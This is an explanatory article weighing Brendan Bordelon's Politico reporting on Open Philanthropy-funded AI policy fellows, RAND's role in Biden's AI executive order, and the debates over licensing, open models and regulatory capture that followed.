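# Brendan Bordelon's Politico reporting and the claim that effective altruists captured Washington's AI policy

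## What did Bordelon report about effective altruist money in Washington?

Brendan Bordelon covers technology lobbying in Washington for Politico. Between October 2023 and May 2024, he wrote a series of articles about donors and nonprofits that were paying some of the people who advised Congress, federal agencies and think tanks on artificial intelligence. These funders worried that AI might cause a catastrophe.

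Much of the money came from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, including human extinction. The main funder in Bordelon's account was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It provided the money to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists, helps them find positions in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and funds them while they work there.

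The worry behind the series was regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve a private interest instead of the public. Suspicion naturally falls on a donor who stands to gain from a rule and also pays staff who help write it.

Bordelon was not the first at Politico on this ground. Laurie Clarke had written in September 2023 about similar influence on the British government's AI plans. His own articles on the subject, or close to it, ran as follows:

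- 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*: the fellows, the grants and the ties to AI companies.
- 3 December 2023, *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants...*: fellows with industry money behind them, Google's and Microsoft's included.
- Mid-December 2023, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*: RAND and the executive order.
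- 26 December 2023, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*: lawmakers' objections to a grant involving RAND.
- 30 December 2023, *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*: the culture clash between the newcomers and the capital.
- 23 February 2024, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*: the move from fellowships and research into lobbying.
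- 12 May 2024, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*: the industry's counter-lobby.

### The fellows

The October article was mainly about the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in and around the federal government, whom Open Philanthropy was funding through Horizon. Four days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, described the placements. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the chamber's inquiry into AI rules. His three main partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a member of the Judiciary Committee who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security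 and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of the fifteen fellows in the 2022 cohort, which was the first. Two went to Congress, one to Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three went to the executive branch, and the other ten went to think tanks and policy nonprofits such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Several of the fifteen had hosts that work on health or biological threats. Rounds, Young and Blumenthal are not among the 2022 hosts, presumably because their fellows arrived a year later.

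In its 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy told candidates that congressional fellows would research technology policy, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. Bordelon therefore had good grounds for treating the posts as influential, but a job description can't establish what any particular fellow wrote. The placement in Blumenthal's office looks striking next to his licensing plan, but nobody has produced a draft or a witness to show that the fellow helped write it.

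The foundation had advertised the programme and named the fellows on its own website, so calling the influence covert, as Lazzaro did, seems too strong. But a voter in Indiana would have had no particular reason to know who was paying the AI specialist in Senator Young's office.

The arrangement was also legal. Bordelon pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets outside organisations lend staff to government and keep paying them. The Department of the Interior's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program* describes temporary assignments between the federal government and states, universities, tribes and other eligible bodies. An agency can negotiate to pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

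The law therefore allows very different deals. A nonprofit can pay the whole salary, or the government can reimburse it, as it did for Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Georgetown kept him on its payroll and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to records that the Washington Examiner drew on for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It is hard to say how common either deal is, because the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency in charge of the programme lacked complete and accurate data on its use. Lazzaro describes the Act as covering Capitol Hill as well, but official descriptions concern federal agencies, and in Congress each chamber's ethics rules also govern fellows on outside pay.

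### The grants

Bordelon's second line of evidence was a set of grants, whose amounts readers can check almost to the dollar. Besides Horizon, the important recipients were RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US government, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Both have ties to Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND.

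| Recipient | Bordelon's figure | Funder's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| First fellowship cohort, 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 |
| RAND, emerging technology | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND, biosecurity | $10 million | $14 million |
| CSET, launch in 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| CSET, later support | $42 million | $38.92 million and $8 million, both in 2021 |

Bordelon's figures differ little from those in other sources, and most of the differences suggest he did not inflate them. Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for its biosecurity gift to RAND, perhaps because it added to the gift later. Bordelon's figure of $42 million for CSET matches the one in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. Open Philanthropy's own entries, including *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging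 Technology*, bring its total for CSET to about $102 million, compared with $97 million from Bordelon's two figures.

The $5.5 million came with unusual freedom. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, leaves the spending to Matheny's discretion. He put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund for policymakers. In explaining the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted policymakers to get good advice on AI, and that it admired Matheny for being unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. So the foundation was openly trying to shape what Washington heard. But it also listed, as one of the grant's risks, that CSET might attract regulation to AI too early and do harm. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder was set on regulation from the start,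 though the foundation could have changed its mind by 2023.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon reported that the foundation had a commercial stake in AI through its links to two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without that stake, its grants would show that a rich couple had strong opinions, but not that they had a conflict of interest.

The best evidence is the funder's own disclosure. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, it said that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged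 to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, and Daniela became its president. She and Karnofsky married, and he has acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her.

The Washington Examiner notes that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic and on a Horizon board.

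None of these facts depends on an anonymous source. They show that people who gave the money or directed some of it had family and financial reasons to care how Anthropic and OpenAI fared, but not that anyone chose a fellow or asked for a rule with those reasons in mind.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Bordelon attributed the objection to named critics. Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the AI industry was putting its own staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws for their field. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also includes his complaint. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, objected on similar grounds.

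The word "industry" is in square brackets in the published quotation from Stretton, so an editor supplied it. The fellows' pay came from a philanthropic programme, not from OpenAI or Anthropic, so his charge as worded holds only if the foundation counts as part of the industry. The ties described above give some support to that. Even if it doesn't, a private funder with views on AI policy was paying people to work on AI policy inside Congress. Whether that was improper depends on how much control the funder had.

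Horizon and Open Philanthropy both answered that it had none. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon and runs it, gave his fullest reply some weeks later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that he had run the fellowship independently from the start, that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of their old employers. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles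 Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in the conservative magazine The New American.

Levine's denial fits the later years better than the first. Open Philanthropy issued the 2021 call in its own name, and said that outside advisers would help it evaluate applications, that it would introduce candidates to hiring managers, that it would pay some fellows directly, and that any renewal would need its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. On paper, this was the foundation's programme, though Zwetsloot may have done all of the work without interference from the foundation. The call also asked for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. This made the pool more likely to include people who already shared the funder's priorities, though it did not test applicants' opinions.

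Zwetsloot also pointed out that Horizon had other donors, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy names two, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. This is less reassuring given how much Good Ventures gave. The Washington Examiner put its 2023 grants to Horizon at $11.8 million, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot's claim that hosts set the fellows' work is easier to believe, because Senate offices don't usually let a junior fellow choose the senator's policy. The Examiner also later counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

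### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon's October article covered RAND's grants and also reported an email from Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, about a proposal to license AI developers, which critics thought would protect the biggest companies. The email is good documentary evidence that RAND staff were taking part in the argument over licensing, but it is not evidence of why they held their view.

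In the mid-December article, Bordelon reported that RAND had helped draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. He reported that RAND was particularly involved in section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on the models' training and safety test results.

RAND clearly contributed to the executive order. In October, its chief executive, Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner also quotes these words. Matheny may have been flattering his staff a little.

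Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed to the order. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research the important topics of the day and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson described the work on the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. Bordelon reported a larger role, in which Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. Both accounts appear in a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz was attacking RAND and plainly preferred Bordelon's account.

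The bigger version of the claim, like the article's sharpest phrase, seems to rest on people Bordelon did not name. An AI researcher told him that RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions instead of helping the administration with its own priorities. The conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the line. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing who first thought of the reporting rule, and an anonymous researcher's word is weak evidence of that.

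Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 is the one public document that bears on the question. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, all six of his recommendations ended up in the order. If so, that would fit with RAND having written the section. It would fit about as well if the White House and RAND had both drawn on ideas already circulating that summer, or if officials had asked RAND to work up a plan they favoured.

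In October 2023, the month of the order, RAND received a further $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the uses of the grant as technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for the study of China and a research fund. Nothing in that list connects the grant to the order.

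### The "culture clash" article

Bordelon's 30 December article covered friction between the people whom EA money had helped bring to Washington and the people who had worked on technology policy there for years. It included talk of EA as a "cult" and relied on anonymous sources. It also included on-the-record replies from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and from Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

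The anonymous descriptions of colleagues as zealots are the weakest evidence in the series, at least on the question of capture. Unlike a grant to RAND, they can't be checked, and readers can't tell whether a speaker had just lost an argument or a job to the person described. Some of the speakers may have had good reason to fear for their careers, since one funder paid for so much of the field. But even if they were all right about the newcomers' temperament, that would be little evidence of who wrote section 4.

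## What did AI ethics researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists make of it?

Bordelon's articles appealed to people who disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy. AI ethics researchers, most of whom study harms from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, wanted more regulation of those systems. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, wanted less regulation of any kind. Open-source advocates mainly wanted developers to stay free to publish their models for anyone to download.

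Two of these groups' arguments, that the network was potentially "boxing out other worries" and "benefiting top AI companies", were already in the subheading of the October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The arguments about open models and about a single hidden group came more from other people.

### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, were both sources for the October article. Raji had attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers. She called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint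 for an AI Bill of Rights, called it "speculative science fiction" and wanted to know how likely any of these catastrophes were. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Congress pays attention to technology rarely and briefly, so it may get only one chance to pass an important AI law.
2. Funders worried about extinction support many of the experts who advise Congress on AI.
3. Those experts persuade lawmakers to put future catastrophes first.
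4. Therefore Congress will probably neglect bias, loss of privacy, impersonation and other harms that AI already causes.

The argument depends most on the first premise, because a Congress with plenty of time could deal with both kinds of harm. Venkatasubramanian said "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". The third premise also has some support. After RAND's Alstott and others testified to senators about existential risks, Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Romney's fear doesn't show that Congress neglected a privacy bill. The two researchers were making a prediction in October 2023, and neither pointed to a bill on present harms that had already lost its place.

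Other critics of the AI industry soon praised the article or used it. They included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning; Émile Torres, a philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism; and Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised Biden on competition policy. Their support helped the argument spread, but it isn't further evidence about Congress.

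RAND's spokesman, Hiday, replied in the article that the "analytic community can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks" alongside other effects of the technology. He is surely right about analysts, since RAND can hire one team to study bioweapons and another to study biased software. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which can't hire more legislators to take on more issues, and Hiday didn't address that.

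Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the argument most carefully, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They looked at four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. They judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported". Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as extreme risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Funding for ethics organisations and searches for AI ethics also did not fall while fear of extinction was in the news.

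These are good examples, but they come from a president and a governor, and the ethics researchers' complaint was about a legislature with room for only one bill. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so their verdict is not quite neutral.

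Evidence about ordinary people supports the same conclusion and has the same gap. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read stories about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that describes their work, treats this as evidence that such stories don't distract individuals from current harms, but leaves open what happens to funding and official agendas. Attention to one risk could still displace another there, because a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing, while a survey respondent can worry about everything at once.

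In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji also complained that this loose alliance had far less money and organisation than the effective altruists. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she told Bordelon. The grants described above make her point about money plausible.

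### Licensing and the leading companies

The other argument in the October article concerned licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission before working on advanced AI. Blumenthal had proposed it together with Senator Josh Hawley, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt something like it. Raji thought that it would "cement" the lead of a few companies. Her case has these steps:

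1. Only some companies could afford to meet the conditions of a licence.
2. Licensing would therefore protect those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from competition.
3. Experts with Open Philanthropy money were promoting licensing, and the foundation had ties to both companies.
4. Therefore the foundation's money could help to entrench companies close to it.

Bordelon documented the first half of the third premise well. On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, about licensing. He said he had shared his detailed plan, which aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He told the email's recipients that the plan was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet because, according to Hiday, it was not yet final. Matheny recommended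 licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that had received an Open Philanthropy grant specifically for his work.

Raji's claim was about what licensing would do, so she could be right even if everyone who supported it sincerely feared a catastrophe. People who later cited her claim tended to present this effect as a motive. Bordelon had reported only her worry that the experts could help lock in the firms in Open Philanthropy's network. According to The New American, though, Raji contends that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licensing *because* it would lock in those firms.

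The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also questioned the sponsors' motives, writing of a "cynical astroturf campaign" in a social media post responding to Bordelon's reporting. Astroturfing is paid advocacy that its sponsors pass off as a grassroots movement. The sponsors were rich, but the campaign was cynical only if they didn't believe their own warnings, and nothing in the series shows that. Moskovitz had told Bordelon that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into his philanthropy. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, had his own financial interest in defeating the rules.

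Economists have long expected something like what Raji feared. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, repeats George Stigler's classic claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" it governs. The risk of capture is greater when technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, and all three conditions apply to AI. That risk is a good reason to be suspicious of any licensing bill, but it isn't evidence that a particular foundation captured one.

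Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, challenged the second premise, arguing that rules limited to frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, would put costs "specifically" on companies with vast resources. He said startups and independent researchers would benefit because they build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need to comply. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts disputed this, and quoted Venkatasubramanian, who said that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

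Both men can be right, because they have different competitors in mind. Suppose a rule applies only to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A twenty-person company that makes software for dentists would be exempt, and might even benefit if the rule slowed down the largest companies. But a startup trying to overtake OpenAI would have to comply just as it became a serious rival, while OpenAI would already have the lawyers and safety staff. How much this protects the leaders depends on what a licence costs and how much discretion the regulator has, and nobody in the article gave figures for either.

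The companies did not agree about licensing either. In June 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had posted on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", the same reason Raji gave. Anthropic's spokespeople declined to comment on the record, and one founder's post does not establish company policy. Still, public opposition from a founder of one of the supposed beneficiaries weakens the idea of a joint plan, though it doesn't show that Raji was wrong about licensing's effect. Senator Ted Cruz later used the argument about incumbents for his own purposes.

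### Open models and the bioweapons studies

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Open-source advocates value publishing weights because it lets people use and study AI without a large company's permission. Some safety researchers fear that future models could help someone make a biological weapon.

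Bordelon connected this dispute to effective altruism in his December article on the culture clash, also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He listed "restrictions on open-source models," along with licensing and reporting rules, among the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting.

The strongest case that the funding had affected the evidence came from an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, who did not cite Bordelon. In November 2023 1a3orn was circulating *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the research behind a Centre for the Governance of AI paper that concluded some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn followed up all the paper's citations on biological weapons. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether a person could easily have found the same information without a language model, and whether people are held back from making such weapons by a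 lack of information or by the laboratory work.

The studies were poorly designed to answer the first question. In one, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them some worrying answers. In another, which came out while 1a3orn was writing, people with some knowledge of biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. They found several, but not all, of the necessary steps. Neither study had a comparison group that used only a search engine. Anthropic had reported that models could give some help beyond what was available on the internet, but had not published the data.

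1a3orn then traced the money. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two authors of the student study worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The resulting argument is:

1. Policy papers use the danger of bioweapons to justify limits on publishing weights.
2. The experiments that they cite could not have shown that open models add nothing to the danger.
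3. One foundation paid many of the people who ran the experiments and many of those who cited them.
4. Therefore the citations give an impression of much stronger evidence than there is.

The second premise is enough to support most of this conclusion, whoever paid, because a study with no comparison group can't measure how much a chatbot helps beyond what a search engine offers. The third premise matters for explaining how the weak evidence arose, but 1a3orn was undecided between two explanations. The foundation might have honestly wanted to know the answer and the researchers forgot the control group, or it might have got the footnotes it wanted for a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn also allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

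Readers of the essay replied that it had overstated what the governance paper recommended. The paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are already too risky. It recommended that developers assess each new model and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. The correction is fair, but, as 1a3orn answered, the paper supported its near-term advice with fears about models that might come much later. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher whose work 1a3orn had used to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle was based. The foundation was therefore probably not paying only for convenient results.

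The essay spread beyond the forums where such arguments usually stay. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that some AI researchers shared it on social media.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known defender of open models in these arguments, and he joined the one over Bordelon's December article in an exchange with Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe. The Decoder, in its coverage of the bioweapons research, reported that LeCun thought people overstated the risks of open models and that the real danger was regulation leaving AI in the hands of a few corporations. He shared Raji's worry about concentration, but his remedy was to publish models freely. Meta stood to benefit from this because it was giving its models away.

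Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, similarly accuses big AI companies in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors. He names neither Bordelon nor effective altruism, and the accusation does not depend on them. It did not in July 2026 either, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) lists David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who saw a risk of regulatory capture. However, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that month that he did not support a ban on Chinese open models, which the administration was reportedly considering.

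### The accelerationists' version

"Beff Jezos" is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped to start effective accelerationism, a movement whose name is a play on effective altruism. His account posted about the "same mafia". His argument seems to be that one group of people pays the advisers, runs the think tanks and owns part of the companies, and that the country should reject the group's rules because they will serve the group.

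The ties Bordelon reported make the mafia claim somewhat plausible, since the same few names keep coming up. But a mafia takes orders, and these people disagreed in public about licensing, the policy that was supposed to enrich them, which Altman wanted and Clark did not. Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, had also told Bordelon that it funded many people who didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe, and that the idea of a financial motive was "misguided". A spokesman has reason to say so, but outsiders can at least test his claim about the grantees.

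The conclusion also goes much further than the premises. If a self-interested group wrote a bad rule, that is a reason to write a better one, which is what the ethics researchers wanted. Raji, for one, wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Rules on those subjects would bind companies that already sell AI products, including many startups that accelerationists want to protect. Both groups could use Bordelon's reporting against a licensing bill, but they would be on opposite sides of a bill on bias or privacy.

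### In the scholarly literature

Scholars have used the series mainly as a record of what these groups hold against each other. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the supposed split between people who work on AI ethics and people who work on preventing catastrophe. Its September 2024 revision cites two of Bordelon's articles. It cites the October article for the ethics camp's complaints about conflicts of interest among political advisers, the other side's coordination and skill at placing sympathetic people in influential posts, and red tape that protects large companies. It cites the February 2024 article on lobbying for the complaint that the catastrophe camp had shaped governments' responses to AI.

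These citations add no independent evidence, because Bristow and colleagues were describing grievances, not testing them. They also think the picture of two camps is a caricature that leaves out other groups, including accelerationists and the open-source community. They cite Bordelon's October article for the opposite side's grievances too. People who worry about catastrophe complain that ethics researchers answer them with insults instead of arguments, and the article is one of the sources given for the word "fearmongering", which Venkatasubramanian used in it.

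## How did the reporting enter fights over frontier AI regulation?

Within two months of Bordelon's first article, members of Congress were making complaints similar to those of the critics in it, though it isn't clear that they got them from him. But by the following summer, a senator was citing him in footnotes.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency Biden had directed by executive order to set up an AI Safety Institute. Much of their complaint was about procedure. According to Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition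 or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

The lawmakers also attacked the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". In a footnote, they cited a RAND study on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. They did not mention effective altruism or Politico, or name the groups in line for the grants. Bordelon's article on RAND and the executive order came out just after the letter, so it can't have prompted the letter. His October article might have, but the committee oversees NIST and would probably have objected to grants without a competition anyway.

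Bordelon made the connection himself on 26 December, in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, told him RAND was one of the two groups. They also said lawmakers and their staff were uneasy about RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment. NIST said it had not made any decisions and was exploring a competitive process.

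The footnote makes RAND's involvement plausible. The evidence for the lawmakers' motive is weaker because it comes from two unnamed people, one of whom worked for a company with its own interest in AI rules. A day later, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) left out most of this uncertainty, attributing the worry about RAND to Congress itself in its headline.

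### Senator Cruz's footnotes

It is much easier to show that Ted Cruz drew on Bordelon's reporting. On 1 July 2024, Cruz wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and in April the White House had announced that they had met every 180-day deadline after hiring only 150 people into AI jobs. Cruz suspected that staff on loan under the IPA had done some of the work. In the letter to NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he asked for a list of those staff, a description of their work and copies of their agreements by 15 July.

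Cruz also cited a 2022 Politico article by Alex Thompson about Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and a January 2024 article by Mohar Chatterjee and Bordelon about the campaign against the executive order. He relied on a March 2024 New York Post story by Dana Kennedy for the fellows' placements. On 13 September he wrote to Matheny, again from the Senate Commerce Committee, about RAND's part in drafting the order. That letter cites Bordelon in six footnotes.

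| What Cruz wrote | His source | What he changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| July: critics had "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows served their funders | Bordelon, October 2023 | Stretton's objection was to fellows in Congress; Cruz applied it to federal agencies |
| July: the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" | Chatterjee and Bordelon, January 2024 | He cited an article about the order's opponents for a claim about its effects |
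| July: Schmidt used the IPA to place associates in the White House science office | Thompson, 2022 | He put a separate story about a different donor beside the one about EA |
| July: Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council, Defense and Commerce | Kennedy, March 2024 | Horizon's fellows became Moskovitz's |
| July: "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside | None | Two rich men became companies |
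| September: RAND gave the White House "substantial" drafts | Bordelon, December 2023 | Little |
| September: Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | Bordelon, February 2024 | A foundation with ties to Anthropic and OpenAI became part of them |
| September: RAND had helped the administration censor social media | RAND reports, federal contract records, Fox News | The whole charge |

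The important change in July was Cruz's claim that large AI companies were advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" inside the government. He inferred this from payments by Schmidt, who no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz, who no longer worked at Facebook. The sentence making the claim begins "In effect" and has no footnote. Cruz could have cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which Bordelon had reported, to try to connect the payments to an AI company, but he didn't mention it. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, went further and called the people on loan "Big Tech AI employees".

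Cruz also wrote that the IPA let agencies obtain talent "at no cost", but he noted in the same letter that NSF had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, so the government was evidently paying for some of them. Very few of the people in those positions can have had anything to do with effective altruism, since Bordelon had counted little more than a dozen Horizon fellows in all of Washington. Cruz did not ask about fellows in Congress, although Bordelon had reported that one worked for the Senate Commerce Committee. Oversight letters naturally go to agencies, but Stretton had seen the conflict of interest in Congress.

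The phrase "charitable arm" in the letter to RAND gets the direction of the money wrong. Open Philanthropy's funds came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from AI companies, and the foundation had given money to OpenAI. Cruz also cited Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust as a sign of RAND's closeness to the industry, along with Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND scientist and "effective altruism advocate" who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. She left after the board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, so she is an odd example of an alliance with the company.

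Cruz also wrote that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to censor Americans and now saw AI regulation as an opportunity to do the same. In 2021 and 2022, RAND had won Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, and in April 2024 it had published a paper on AI-generated misinformation. Cruz therefore presented RAND's work on the order as a continuation of its work on censorship, and called NIST's safety standards "woke". He asked for details of RAND's misinformation grants and its role in the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) also lists a request about meetings.

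None of that came from Bordelon, and it is hard to reconcile with what his sources had told him. Raji had complained that worry about extinction was drawing attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. But Cruz cited the same reporting in a letter that accused RAND of caring too much about misinformation.

### How the press retold the story

Journalists began describing a foundation as an industry within days of the October article, before Cruz did. They also changed the story to suit different audiences.

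On the day the Politico article came out, TYT (2023), a left-wing online news programme, told viewers that because Horizon was a nonprofit, nobody could know how much Open Philanthropy had spent on its fellows since the first grant. The Washington Examiner later published a figure for Good Ventures' gifts. In Fortune, Lazzaro moved from the foundation to "Silicon Valley forces", then to the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Those companies were not paying the fellows. Her point that industries buy influence in many ways was fair, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that Big Tech funded Horizon.

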